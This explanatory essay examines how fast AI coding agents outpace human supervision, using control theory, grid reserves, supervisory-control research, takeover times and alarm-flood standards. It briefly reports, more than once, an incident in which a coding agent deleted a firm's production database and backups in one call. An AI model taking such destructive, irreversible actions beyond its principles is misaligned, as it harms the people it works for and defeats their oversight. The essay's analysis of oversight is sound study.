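# Fast AI action loops and slow human supervision

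## What are the fast loop and the supervisory loop?

Many automated systems act faster than their supervisors can follow. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, edits and runs software for a user, may issue a command every few seconds. If the user checks on it every 15 minutes while doing other work, the agent can issue about 200 commands between checks, many of them building on earlier results. If the third command was a mistake, much of the later work may depend on it by the time the user finds out.

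The quarter of an hour is invented, but the pace of the commands comes from usage data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median turn of about 45 seconds in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's prompt and the agent's next stop. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports an average of around 10 actions per prompt, and sometimes over 100. Dividing 45 seconds by 10 actions gives 4.5 seconds per action, a rough estimate because it combines a median from one sample with an average from another. *SWE-chat*, by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), recorded 2 million agent actions and 229,000 prompts from open-source developers, or nearly nine actions per prompt, though most of its data also came from Claude Code. The user is probably still at the screen during a typical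 turn but may not be during the longest ones. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in Anthropic's data at the peak in January 2026, and almost an hour or more in SWE-chat.

### Cycle time, latency and throughput

A control loop repeatedly measures the state of a process, compares it with a goal, and acts, as a thermostat does. The cycle time is how long one pass takes.

Two loops run at once while the coding agent works. The fast loop is the automated cycle of sensing, choosing and acting, which repeats without a person taking part each time. The agent reads an error message, picks an edit, makes it, runs the tests and reads the new output. The supervisory loop is the human cycle of noticing, understanding, deciding and intervening, which people use to try to govern the fast loop.

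Latency is the time from an event to an effective human response to it. It is longer than a reaction time, because it includes the wait until somebody looks. If a user looks in every *T* minutes and mistakes fall at random moments, the average wait is *T*/2, so that

average latency = *T*/2 + time to understand + time to decide + time to intervene.

The number of further actions the agent takes during the latency is the latency divided by the fast loop's cycle time. If the user checks every 15 minutes and the agent acts every 4.5 seconds, the wait for the next check averages seven and a half minutes, in which the agent takes 100 actions. If the user then spends five minutes working out what went wrong while the agent keeps running, it takes about 67 more.

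An agent can outpace its supervisor with a single action. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, with one call to its cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the founder's account that the deletion took nine seconds. A user who checked every minute would most likely have missed it.

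Throughput is the number of actions or alerts that a supervisor can examine properly in a given time. If a user needs 30 seconds to read and judge one command, they can examine two a minute, while the agent issues about 13. Unexamined commands then accumulate at about 11 a minute, reaching about 170 after 15 minutes. Unless the agent waits, about 85% of its commands go unread, however attentive the user is.

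A supervisory loop can have low latency without high throughput, and vice versa. Someone ready to press the stop key may respond within a second or two but have judged very few of the agent's actions. A team of auditors may examine every action and finish a month late. Tempo mismatch includes both cases where harm becomes irreversible before the supervisory loop completes one cycle and cases where work arrives faster than supervisors can examine it.

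### Supervisory control

Engineers studied this arrangement long before coding agents existed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, worked on the control of aircraft, power plants and undersea vehicles. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defines supervisory control as a person interpreting what is happening with a computer's help and giving subgoals to a computer, which then works towards them automatically. Sheridan's diagrams show an upper loop that runs through the person and a lower loop between the computer and the process. He drew a gap in space and time between the two, which may come from transmission delays, a narrow communication channel, or one person dividing attention among several machines.

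In *Automation*, Sheridan lists six jobs for the human supervisor: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Work with coding agents fits this scheme fairly well. Anthropic used a classifier to attribute decisions in its sessions to the user or the agent, and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Some users also supervise more than one agent. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent.

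Sheridan's description of the machines in the lower loop as "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots" fits fast AI less well. Close watching, diagnosing and intervening all take human time while the machine is running, and a faster machine leaves less time for them. People can plan before the run and learn after it at whatever pace they like.

The trigger for the supervisory loop also differs between workplaces. In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues describe a dispute about this among researchers of industrial control rooms. On the older view, engineers operate by exception, stepping in when an alarm sounds. Critics held that engineers keep searching the displays for information and manage by staying aware. The difference has a large effect on latency, because an operator who relies on alarms learns of trouble only when one sounds and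 must then start working out the state of the plant. An operator who has kept track presumably needs less time for that.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe how much control a person has over an automated system. When a person is in the loop, they must approve an action before it happens. When a person is on the loop, the system acts unless they stop it. When people are out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an action while the system runs. These are coarse categories on a continuum from manual work to full automation, and a single product can offer more than one. Claude Code requires the user to approve each action by default, which puts the user in the loop. Anthropic says users can also turn on automatic approval and interrupt when something looks wrong, which puts them on the loop.

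This choice determines which human limit matters most. When every action waits for approval, nothing happens until a person responds, so latency causes delay but no other damage. The fast loop slows to human pace, and throughput becomes the problem because a user who faces 200 requests may start to approve them unread. This is nominal approval, a required approval given without the time or information to judge the action. When the person is on the loop, the machine keeps its speed and safety depends on how quickly the person can respond.

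A supervisor's position can also vary from action to action within one job. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports the PocketOS founder's complaint that the cloud provider's interface carried out the deletion with no confirmation step. For that call, the firm was in practice out of the loop, whatever oversight it had over the rest of the agent's work.

### The OODA loop

Military writers usually discuss speed in terms of the OODA loop, which John Boyd, a US Air Force officer and former fighter pilot, developed in briefings from the 1970s onwards. The letters stand for four steps:

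- Observe: gather information about the situation.
- Orient: make sense of it in the light of training, experience and expectations.
- Decide: choose what to do.
- Act: do it, which changes the situation and gives the next observation something new to pick up.

Boyd put the most weight on orientation, because it shapes what people notice and which options occur to them. He was thinking about contests, where the side that completes its cycles sooner acts before its opponent has understood the situation, and the opponent's picture falls further out of date with each cycle.

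"Compressing" the loop means making each pass take less time. Different ways of doing this leave people with very different roles. A sensor that reports in one second instead of a minute speeds up observation and may give a commander more time to decide. A machine that picks the target and fires shortens the loop by taking over the decision. People can also decide in advance that a given observation will trigger the action directly. A claim that AI compresses the OODA loop is therefore hard to judge without knowing which steps got shorter and who used to do them. Some military writers expect the race for faster loops to end in "hyperwar", fighting too fast for human decisions.

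### Layers of control

Boyd's scheme follows one actor through one cycle. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people work with complex machinery, instead treat people and their machines as one "joint cognitive system". For a flight crew and its automation, they ask how well the two together control the aircraft. In Hollnagel's Extended Control Model, this joint system runs four loops at the same time. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues applied the model to airliner cockpits in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*. The last column below extends it to coding agents as an illustration.

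| Layer | What happens there | In the cockpit | With a coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking | Direct, moment-to-moment action | Autopilot or pilot moves the control surfaces | Running a command, changing a line |
| Regulating | Setting and checking the values that the plan needs | Selecting a heading, altitude or speed | Choosing which file to edit next |
| Monitoring | Following the plan and revising it | Watching fuel, weather and flight path; replanning the route | Comparing progress with the task |
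| Targeting | Setting and ranking the goals | Considering another runway or airport | Deciding what to build, or whether to stop |

The lower layers generally cycle faster, and automation usually takes them over first, but it can extend to higher layers. Anthropic counted about eight agent actions per prompt when users kept most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. So people tend to check in less often as the machine takes over higher layers.

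On this view, a difference in speed between layers is ordinary and often welcome. A captain shouldn't have to approve each movement of the ailerons, for example. But information must pass regularly between the layers, so that goals reach the bottom and signs of trouble reach the top. Woltjer and colleagues studied how crews moved between layers in a flight simulator. Twelve airline crews flew a Boeing 747 scenario in which a bird strike stopped one engine and damaged two others, and ten crews flew an Airbus A330 through a lightning strike and a series of faults. In the 747 scenario, crews that industry experts rated higher tended to move back and forth between layers more often. Weaker crews made plans that nobody carried out, or noticed something at the controls and never used it in their planning. The samples are small and the researchers classified the videos themselves, so the evidence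 is suggestive at best, but it makes it plausible that the danger lies in the link between the loops.

Hollnagel also distinguishes four modes by how much control a person or team has at a given moment. In the strategic mode there is plenty of time, and people plan far ahead with several goals in view. In the tactical mode time is adequate, and they follow known procedures and short-term plans. In the opportunistic mode there is barely enough time, and they act out of habit or on whatever stands out, such as the loudest alarm. In the scrambled mode time has run out, and the choice of action is close to random. Hollnagel claims that control and time are linked, so losing one may mean losing the other. A hurried person picks a poor action, which uses up time and makes the next choice more hurried still, while a good action gains time.

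Stanton and colleagues tested part of this with 24 teams of four, who spent about an hour balancing supply and demand in a simulated gas network. A researcher coded each minute of video into one of the four modes. Of 280 changes of mode, 275 were between neighbours, as Hollnagel's model predicts, and teams left the scrambled mode about as often as they entered it. Teams thus lost control gradually and could regain it. But Stanton and colleagues suggest that no team went straight from strategic to scrambled because nothing in the simulation changed fast enough to cause it, so the study did not test the rapid changes that matter with a fast loop. Among the 747 crews, one that made itself enough time to deal with the engines carried out 71% of the actions that the experts expected, while another that talked until time ran short carried out 29%. Supervisors can therefore partly control how much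 time they have, and the user of a coding agent can often get more by pausing the agent.

### Wiener's warning

The worry about speed predates current AI systems. In May 1960, Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who named cybernetics, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*. Wiener (1960) warned that because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". His example was a driver who sees a wall but brakes only after the car has hit it. If a machine finishes before its operator understands what it is doing, human criticism comes too late to be useful, even if the machine is no more intelligent than the operator.

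Wiener also saw that an off switch does not solve the problem, because human action depends on feedback. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. When a machine takes in data faster than people can follow, he argued, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He thought the same problem could arise at slower speeds, and imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production.

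Wiener had no measurements to support this argument, and the learning machines he could point to played checkers. Still, his argument was more careful than a general warning about fast machines. He worried most about action "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete. In that case, he advised being quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into the machine is the one people really want. Many fast loops don't fit this description, because people can undo a bad edit or stop a conveyor belt. The question is when people can still govern a loop that runs hundreds of times between their checks, and when they can only review what it did and occasionally intervene.

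## When does a difference in speed become a loss of control?

Control engineers often deliberately use slow loops to direct fast ones. They usually do this with cascade control, in which a slow outer loop sets a target and a fast inner loop moves the equipment to meet it. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) reviews cascade control among the standard building blocks of industrial control systems.

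In a steam-heated tank of liquid, the outer loop measures the liquid's temperature and, if it is too low, raises the target for steam flow. The inner loop measures the flow and opens the valve until the flow matches the target. If the pressure in the steam line drops, the inner loop opens the valve further within seconds, before the liquid cools, so the outer loop may never have to correct for the drop.

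Cascade control depends on the inner loop being faster than the outer loop. If the valve responds slowly, the temperature controller raises its target, measures no effect, raises it again, and gets far too much steam once the valve catches up. NPTEL's *Other control strategies*, a set of university course notes, says cascade control has little or no advantage unless the inner process is significantly faster. APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control* says the inner loop should be at least three times as fast, because otherwise the two loops can become unstable together. Control Global's *Cascade control recommendation tips* (2014) recommends at least four times.

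Engineers call this gap time-scale separation. When it is wide enough, the inner loop settles before the outer loop acts again, so engineers can design the outer loop as if its commands took effect at once. The figures of three and four are rules of thumb for the minimum separation, and neither has a corresponding maximum.

Human organisations work in a similar way. In *Formal Representations of Complex Joint Human-Machine Systems*, Worm notes that soldiers and their squad leaders usually operate over seconds to minutes, and their commanders over hours to days.

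### How the electricity grid separates its loops

The electricity grid shows how people can supervise machinery that reacts much faster than they do. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment. When a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 hertz in Europe, starts to fall. If it falls too far, equipment disconnects automatically and customers lose power.

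Grid operators keep several kinds of reserve for this. Agora Energiewende's *Types of balancing reserves in response to real-time imbalances of supply and demand* gives the European timings:

| Reserve | When it works | What it does | Who or what activates it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | About 5 to 30 seconds | Stops the frequency from falling further | Automatic controls at each power station or battery |
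| Restoration | 30 seconds to 15 minutes | Brings the frequency back to normal | A central controller, with operators calling on some units by hand |
| Replacement | 15 minutes to an hour | Takes over, so that the faster reserves are free again | Mostly operators |

The grid's slowest layer starts after 15 minutes and its fastest after 5 seconds, a ratio of about 180. The ratio for the coding agent and its user is similar, at 200. The grid's operators are normally in control despite the gap, but the coding agent's user may not be, so a speed ratio alone is not enough to establish a loss of control.

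The grid works because its fast layer gives the slower layers time to act. Under a European rule described by the Czech energy regulator, ERU, batteries and other containment units with limited energy must be able to hold full output for at least 15 minutes. In 2018 ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, was deciding how quickly the automatic restoration reserves should reach full output. It had narrowed the choice to 5 or 7.5 minutes, both well within the 15 minutes. The engineers knew the deadline and picked a response time to suit it. ENTSO-E (2018) explained that the time had to be short enough to protect the frequency, but long enough for enough power stations to take part.

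A coding agent that keeps building on a mistake has the opposite effect, because each further action leaves the user more to undo.

### A test for lost control

The comparison that matters is between the time people need and the time they have. People keep control of a fast loop if

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect < time available.

The time available runs from the first detectable sign of trouble until nobody can prevent or undo the harm. The time to take effect includes both the human action and the machine's delay in responding, such as the time a stop order spends in a queue.

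In the PocketOS deletion, even someone watching the screen had at most nine seconds for all four steps. If the first visible sign was the finished deletion, they had no time, unless somebody could recover the data from elsewhere. By contrast, a bad edit to a file with a full version history may stay reversible for months. The user can take a week to respond and still pass the test, even though the agent made the edit in a second.

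Hollnagel's model of control modes contains part of this test. It compares the time available with the time to evaluate (working out what is going on) and the time to select (choosing what to do). These match "understand" and "decide". The other two terms matter more when the supervisor checks a fast machine only occasionally.

People can shorten the evaluation, but their decisions may be less accurate. Neerincx and colleagues point out that time pressure may lower the amount of evidence a person requires before acting. Meeting the deadline is necessary for control but does not guarantee it, because a supervisor can still choose the wrong response.

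Users can also be fast enough on average and still often stop the agent too late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm becomes permanent 12 minutes after the first sign. The user looks every 15 minutes and then needs four minutes to understand the problem, decide and stop the agent. The average wait for the next look is 7.5 minutes, so the average latency is 11.5 minutes, just inside the limit. But the user is in time only if the next look comes within eight minutes of the first sign, and the chance of that is 8 in 15. The other 47% of the time, the stop comes too late. Where the harm is serious, the time available should be compared with the longest plausible latency.

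All this assumes that people could control the machine if they had enough time. Worm lists four conditions for control, drawn from control theory: a goal, a way to determine the system's state, a way to affect that state, and a model of how the system behaves. If any of these is missing, one of the times in the test has no upper limit. A supervisor who cannot see the machine's state will never detect the trouble, and one who cannot stop the machine will never have an effect.

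In a paper in Johnson's *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control* (2002), Björn Johansson, Erik Hollnagel and Åsa Granlund argue that people can in principle detect only what they know to be possible, and in practice mostly what they expect. To notice a deviation, people need some description of the normal or desired state. The designers of a power plant build that description into the alarms and procedures, but commanders at a forest fire have to work it out as they go, and a change in the wind may shift the goal from putting out the fire to getting people away from it.

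The three researchers give the example of a large forest fire in Sweden that spread so fast that the commanders lost contact with their crews. The crews kept working from their own assumptions about the situation, and some were surrounded by fire, though nobody was seriously hurt. The fire, rather than any automation, moved too fast for the commanders, leaving them too little time to find out where it was and tell the crews. The researchers complain that designers tend to respond to such problems by providing more feedback more often, when they should first establish which feedback matters.

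AI agents probably fall somewhere between the power plant and the fire. A grid operator can check one number, the grid's frequency, against a target of 50 hertz. The user of a coding agent can run tests, but much of an open-ended task has no written standard for what is normal, so more frequent reports may not make mistakes easier to spot.

### Too late or too much

People can lose control through latency alone or through throughput alone.

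The PocketOS deletion was purely a latency failure, since anyone could have found the time to examine one call if the system had waited. For a pure throughput failure, imagine a firm whose automated system orders payments and holds each one for a week, during which a reviewer can cancel it. A week is ample time to judge any single payment. But if the system orders 20 payments a minute and each check takes 30 seconds, every minute of operation creates ten minutes of checking. The share that one reviewer can examine is

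share examined = 1 / (actions per minute × minutes per check) = 1 / (20 × 0.5) = 10%.

The firm would need ten reviewers working without a break to examine everything.

These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any stream of actions. A throughput failure can also turn into a latency failure. If the reviewer takes the payments in order, the backlog grows by 18 a minute. After ten minutes, 180 payments are waiting, and the reviewer needs 90 minutes to get through them. If both the system and the reviewer worked around the clock, the wait would reach a week after about 19 hours, and from then on payments would go out before anyone had reviewed them.

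Waits build up even when the reviewer can keep pace on average, because work doesn't arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, actions arrive at random and the time per check varies widely, and

average wait = time per check × share of time busy / (1 − share of time busy).

If each check takes 30 seconds, an action waits an average of 30 seconds when the reviewer is busy half the time, 70 seconds when the reviewer is busy 70% of the time, and four and a half minutes at 90%. A manager who gives idle reviewers more work may therefore use up the time available without realising it.

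The two failures need different remedies. A better stop button shortens the latency but leaves 90% of the payments unread. Hiring a second reviewer doubles the share examined but doesn't help either reviewer understand a difficult case sooner.

The risk of examining only 10% of payments depends on whether mistakes repeat. If the reviewer picks payments at random, a one-off mistake has a 10% chance of being reviewed. If the system makes the same mistake 22 times, the reviewer has about a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Sampling therefore works fairly well for catching a persistent fault, provided the reviewer recognises it, but badly for catching a single disastrous action.

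### How much happens before a stop takes effect?

A simple calculation gives the exposure, meaning the number of irreversible actions that a machine takes between a mistake and an effective stop:

expected irreversible actions = actions per minute × latency in minutes × share that nobody can reverse.

Again with invented numbers, at 20 actions a minute and a latency of 10 minutes, the machine performs 200 actions before the stop takes effect. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being irreversible, two on average cannot be undone, and the chance of at least one irreversible action is about 87%.

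The count of irreversible actions measures how much could go wrong while people are still responding. It includes harmless actions, such as sending most emails, which can't be unsent but do no damage. It also gives all irreversible actions equal weight, although deleting a production database is far worse than sending a hundred clumsy emails.

The formula is most useful for comparing remedies. Halving any of the three factors halves the exposure. Reducing the average from 2 to 0.1 through latency alone would require cutting latency from 10 minutes to 30 seconds, which would be hard for a person who has other work. If the system instead held nine in ten of the irreversible actions for approval, for example through a preset limit on what it may do without asking, the average would fall to 0.2 without anybody reacting faster. The reviewer would then get only about 11 approval requests an hour,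 compared with 1,200 if every action needed approval.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Researchers who study how people work with robots have a formula for the number of machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the observation that a robot tends to do its job less well the longer its user ignores it. The neglect time is how long the user can leave the robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it going again. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", because much of the work happens in the user's head and is hard to time.) The formula is

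fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a machine runs unattended for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. The formula gives 10/2 + 1 = 6 machines. Each machine needs the operator for two of every 12 minutes, so six machines fill the operator's time exactly.

*Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, applies a similar formula to two familiar extremes. A car needs steering almost whenever it is moving, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup, so one person can look after many. Olsen and Goodrich also mention that slowing a robot down is an easy way to increase its neglect time. That is a poor idea if the robot has to arrive quickly, but may work well if it has to survey everything along the way.

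Six is an optimistic figure, because it leaves no time for a machine to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With a one-minute wait, the operator in the example could handle 10/3 + 1 = 4.3 machines, so about four instead of six. Four machines would keep the operator busy for eight minutes in every 12, or 67% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse.

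A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed a problem. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay in a simulation. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones that were attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to replan routes when threats or targets changed, and most also had to order the drones to arm and fire. Each person used one of four displays with different amounts of automated help.

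The average wait in the queue was 35 seconds. The average wait because the operator had not noticed the problem was 264 seconds, more than seven times as long. The researchers counted this second kind of wait only when the operator was not doing anything else, so workload at that moment did not cause these delays. A throughput formula that assumes people always know where to look would leave out the largest source of delay in this experiment.

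More automation helped only partly. With the most automated display, the drones armed and fired on their own unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which put the operator on the loop. Even with this display, counting the waits cut the estimated capacity by 36%, and the largest cut among the four displays was 67%. Another display highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread out the work, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

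Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few participants. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, so the times in seconds don't apply to other settings. But the gap between 35 and 264 seconds is large enough that unnoticed problems were probably the main cause of waiting in this task.

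### Where the formulas break down

Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as an upper limit on capacity. They assume that the machines are all alike and independent of each other, which is often untrue. Crandall and Cummings (2007) also assume that robots perform independent tasks. Independence matters because it spreads the calls for help over time.

Suppose all six machines in the example share a fault and stop at the same moment. The operator deals with them one by one, at two minutes each, so the last machine waits ten minutes and the average wait is five. With a five-minute wait, the corrected formula gives a fan-out of 10/7 + 1, or about 2.4. An operator who coped well with six machines on ordinary days would be badly overloaded. AI agents that run on the same model are likely to share faults like this.

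Correlated errors distort the exposure calculation too. An average of two irreversible actions per incident could mean that most incidents involve a few, or that 19 incidents in 20 involve none and the twentieth involves 40. In the second case, someone who examined ten incidents would have a 60% chance of finding no irreversible actions, and might then reasonably conclude that the system was safe.

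Bursts of activity cause a similar problem. A machine that averages 20 actions a minute may do nothing for nine minutes and then take 200 actions in the tenth. A supervisor who can stop it within one minute would expect to be 20 actions behind, but could be 200 behind.

Both times in the fan-out formula, interaction time and neglect time, vary in practice. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect the total to rise as robots are added, because the user has more robots to choose from and more situations to remember. They also measured neglect time in advance by placing a simulated robot at random, giving it a goal and timing how long it made progress. These times turned out to be too long, because actual users stepped in sooner when they saw the robot heading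 for a dead end or did not trust it with small obstacles. Crandall (2009) calls neglect time and interaction time valuable measures but says they are not rich enough on their own.

For safety, the biggest limitation of neglect time is that it describes performance, whereas control depends on preventing harm. Olsen and Goodrich's simplest robot stops when it meets a rock, so neglecting it only wastes time. A drone that flies into a danger area may be lost before its operator looks back. Suppose each of the six machines can run unattended for ten minutes on average, but once one goes wrong, the operator has three minutes to prevent lasting damage and needs two of them to deal with it. If two machines go wrong together, the operator can save one but not the other, because dealing with both takes four minutes. The operator can therefore guarantee the safety of only one machine, although the fan-out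 formula still gives six.

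## How quickly can people notice, understand and act?

The test for lost control depends on how long people take to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Researchers have measured parts of this response time many times in driving simulators, where the car drives itself until it meets a situation it can't handle and the driver has to take over.

### Taking back the wheel

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time runs from the alert, or from the event if there is no alert, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. The average times from 520 experimental conditions had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers varied more, since these figures are based on averages for each condition.

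The averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to almost 20 seconds. In a 2016 experiment by de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, near the low end, participants took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign (standard deviation 0.24). In a 2018 experiment by Politis and colleagues, which had the highest average, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they took over after an average of 19.8 seconds (standard deviation 9.3). These drivers could presumably have acted sooner. Zhang and colleagues point out that people with time to spare may first check the mirrors or adjust their seat.

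Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of different conditions. The estimated average take-over time is 2.15 seconds in the baseline case, where the driver is looking at something other than the road, hears an alert and has little time before a collision. The estimate rises to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a phone or another device, and to 2.66 seconds if the alert makes no sound. It falls to 1.62 seconds for partly automated cars, whose drivers are supposed to watch the road throughout.

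Real drivers may well be slower than this. Participants responded about a second faster in their second takeover than in their first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. The averages also leave out anyone who never reacted. But nearly all the studies used simulators, where people may feel less need to hurry than on a real road.

Noticing is also easy for the driver, because most of the experiments included an alert. In Cummings and Mitchell's study, operators watching several drones took minutes on average to notice a problem.

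### Regaining understanding

A driver can take the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road. Many experimenters stop timing the response when the steering wheel has turned by two degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10%, and a driver can do either without knowing whether the next lane is free. Some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering, when drivers were mentally busy or had little time.

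Zhang and colleagues also summarise earlier reviews of how much warning drivers need. According to one, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully. According to another, 10 seconds is generally adequate. Both figures are around three times the average take-over time. The extra time is partly a margin for slow drivers and partly time to look around and choose a sensible manoeuvre.

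People who have been watching an automated system do a task perform worse when they suddenly have to do it themselves. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Lisanne Bainbridge described how it arises in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, so the operator gets the hardest cases with little preparation.

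In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, an older kind of AI program that applies stored rules. The researchers varied how much control participants kept, and then the expert system failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

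Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including inattention, complacency and changes in the feedback people received, and concluded that the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing. A person can accept a recommended route without comparing the alternatives, which they would have to do if they worked out the route themselves. If so, a supervisor can watch the screen the whole time and still have to reconstruct the situation when the machine fails. The user of a coding agent may be in the same position after watching it work for 15 minutes.

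Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, distinguish detecting a failure from understanding the system's state. They include the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, where the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. Pilots can take over from an autopilot within seconds, but they have no reason to if they believe it is doing what they asked.

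### How many alarms can one operator handle?

Oil refineries and chemical plants have had to work out how many problems one person can handle. A plant may have thousands of sensors, and when a measurement passes a set limit, an alarm signals that the control-room operator needs to act. The main guides to managing these alarms are EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and the American standard ISA-18.2. EEMUA 191 first appeared in 1999, and its fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024).

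Both guides count new alarms per operator. The figures below come from accounts by the control-system maker ABB, the trade magazine Chemical Engineering and the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE).

| New alarms | What the figure means |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 1 in 10 minutes | Target for steady operation |
| 12 an hour, or 2 in 10 minutes | The most that one operator can manage over the long term |
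| Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes | Target after a major upset |
| More than 10 in 10 minutes | An alarm flood, which lasts until the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes |

At 12 alarms an hour, an operator has five minutes for each. The reviewer in the earlier example, who received about 11 approval requests an hour, would be close to the limit if a request takes as much thought as an alarm. Chemical Engineering says operators may cope with 10 alarms in 10 minutes for short periods, but only if the alarms are simple. Twelve alarms an hour is 288 a day, but it also reports that thousands a day are common in the chemical industry.

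According to Chemical Engineering, these limits rest largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees, not on laboratory measurements. They are still useful as a rough guide to how many alarms a person can handle. By these limits, a supervisor who had to respond to each of a coding agent's commands as an operator responds to an alarm would be in a permanent alarm flood.

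A well-known flood of alarms preceded an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes how a thunderstorm disturbed several parts of the plant that morning and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down most of the affected units but kept the catalytic cracker running. There, pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled, and the liquid escaped into a relief system that couldn't cope. About five hours after the trouble began, a pipe failed and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded.

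The operators had five hours, a long time compared with automated driving, but could not make good use of it. HSE found that too many alarms made their response less effective and that the control screens gave no proper overview of the process. With a false valve reading as well, faster reactions alone would probably not have saved the plant. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Nobody needed to find the faulty valve before shutting the unit down.

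### The nuclear rule on operator action

Nuclear regulators address the same problem by limiting how much a plant's designers may rely on people in the first minutes of an emergency. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that if a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically and keep the plant safe without human help.

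The 30 minutes begin when the control room is alerted that a safety system is needed. Operators use this time to detect the problem, follow how it develops, diagnose it and plan. During that time they may also start a safety system by hand or try to repair one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly. For an action required after the 30 minutes, the plant's owner still has to show that operators can finish it before it is too late for it to work, which is essentially the test for lost control.

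ONR says the half-hour rule rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet know what is happening. The rule is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators take, which would depend on the event and the plant. So it is a safety margin for designers and is not evidence that a diagnosis takes half an hour.

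The United States has a more detailed standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), known as ANSI/ANS-58.8. It sets out when a plant may rely on an operator and when the action must be automatic. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the minimum times from the 1994 edition. In the table, *n* is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch, that the operator must make.

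| Expected frequency of the event, per reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + *n* | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + *n* | 14 |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + *n* | 26 |

Diagnosis takes up most of the total in every row, and the time allowed for it grows as the event becomes rarer and less familiar. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean engineering company, consider a flat 30 minutes too conservative. Their example is a break in the letdown line, which carries coolant out of the reactor circuit. Korean safety analyses assumed that nobody would act for 30 minutes, whereas the American standard would let analysts assume that operators act after 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how often such a break is expected.

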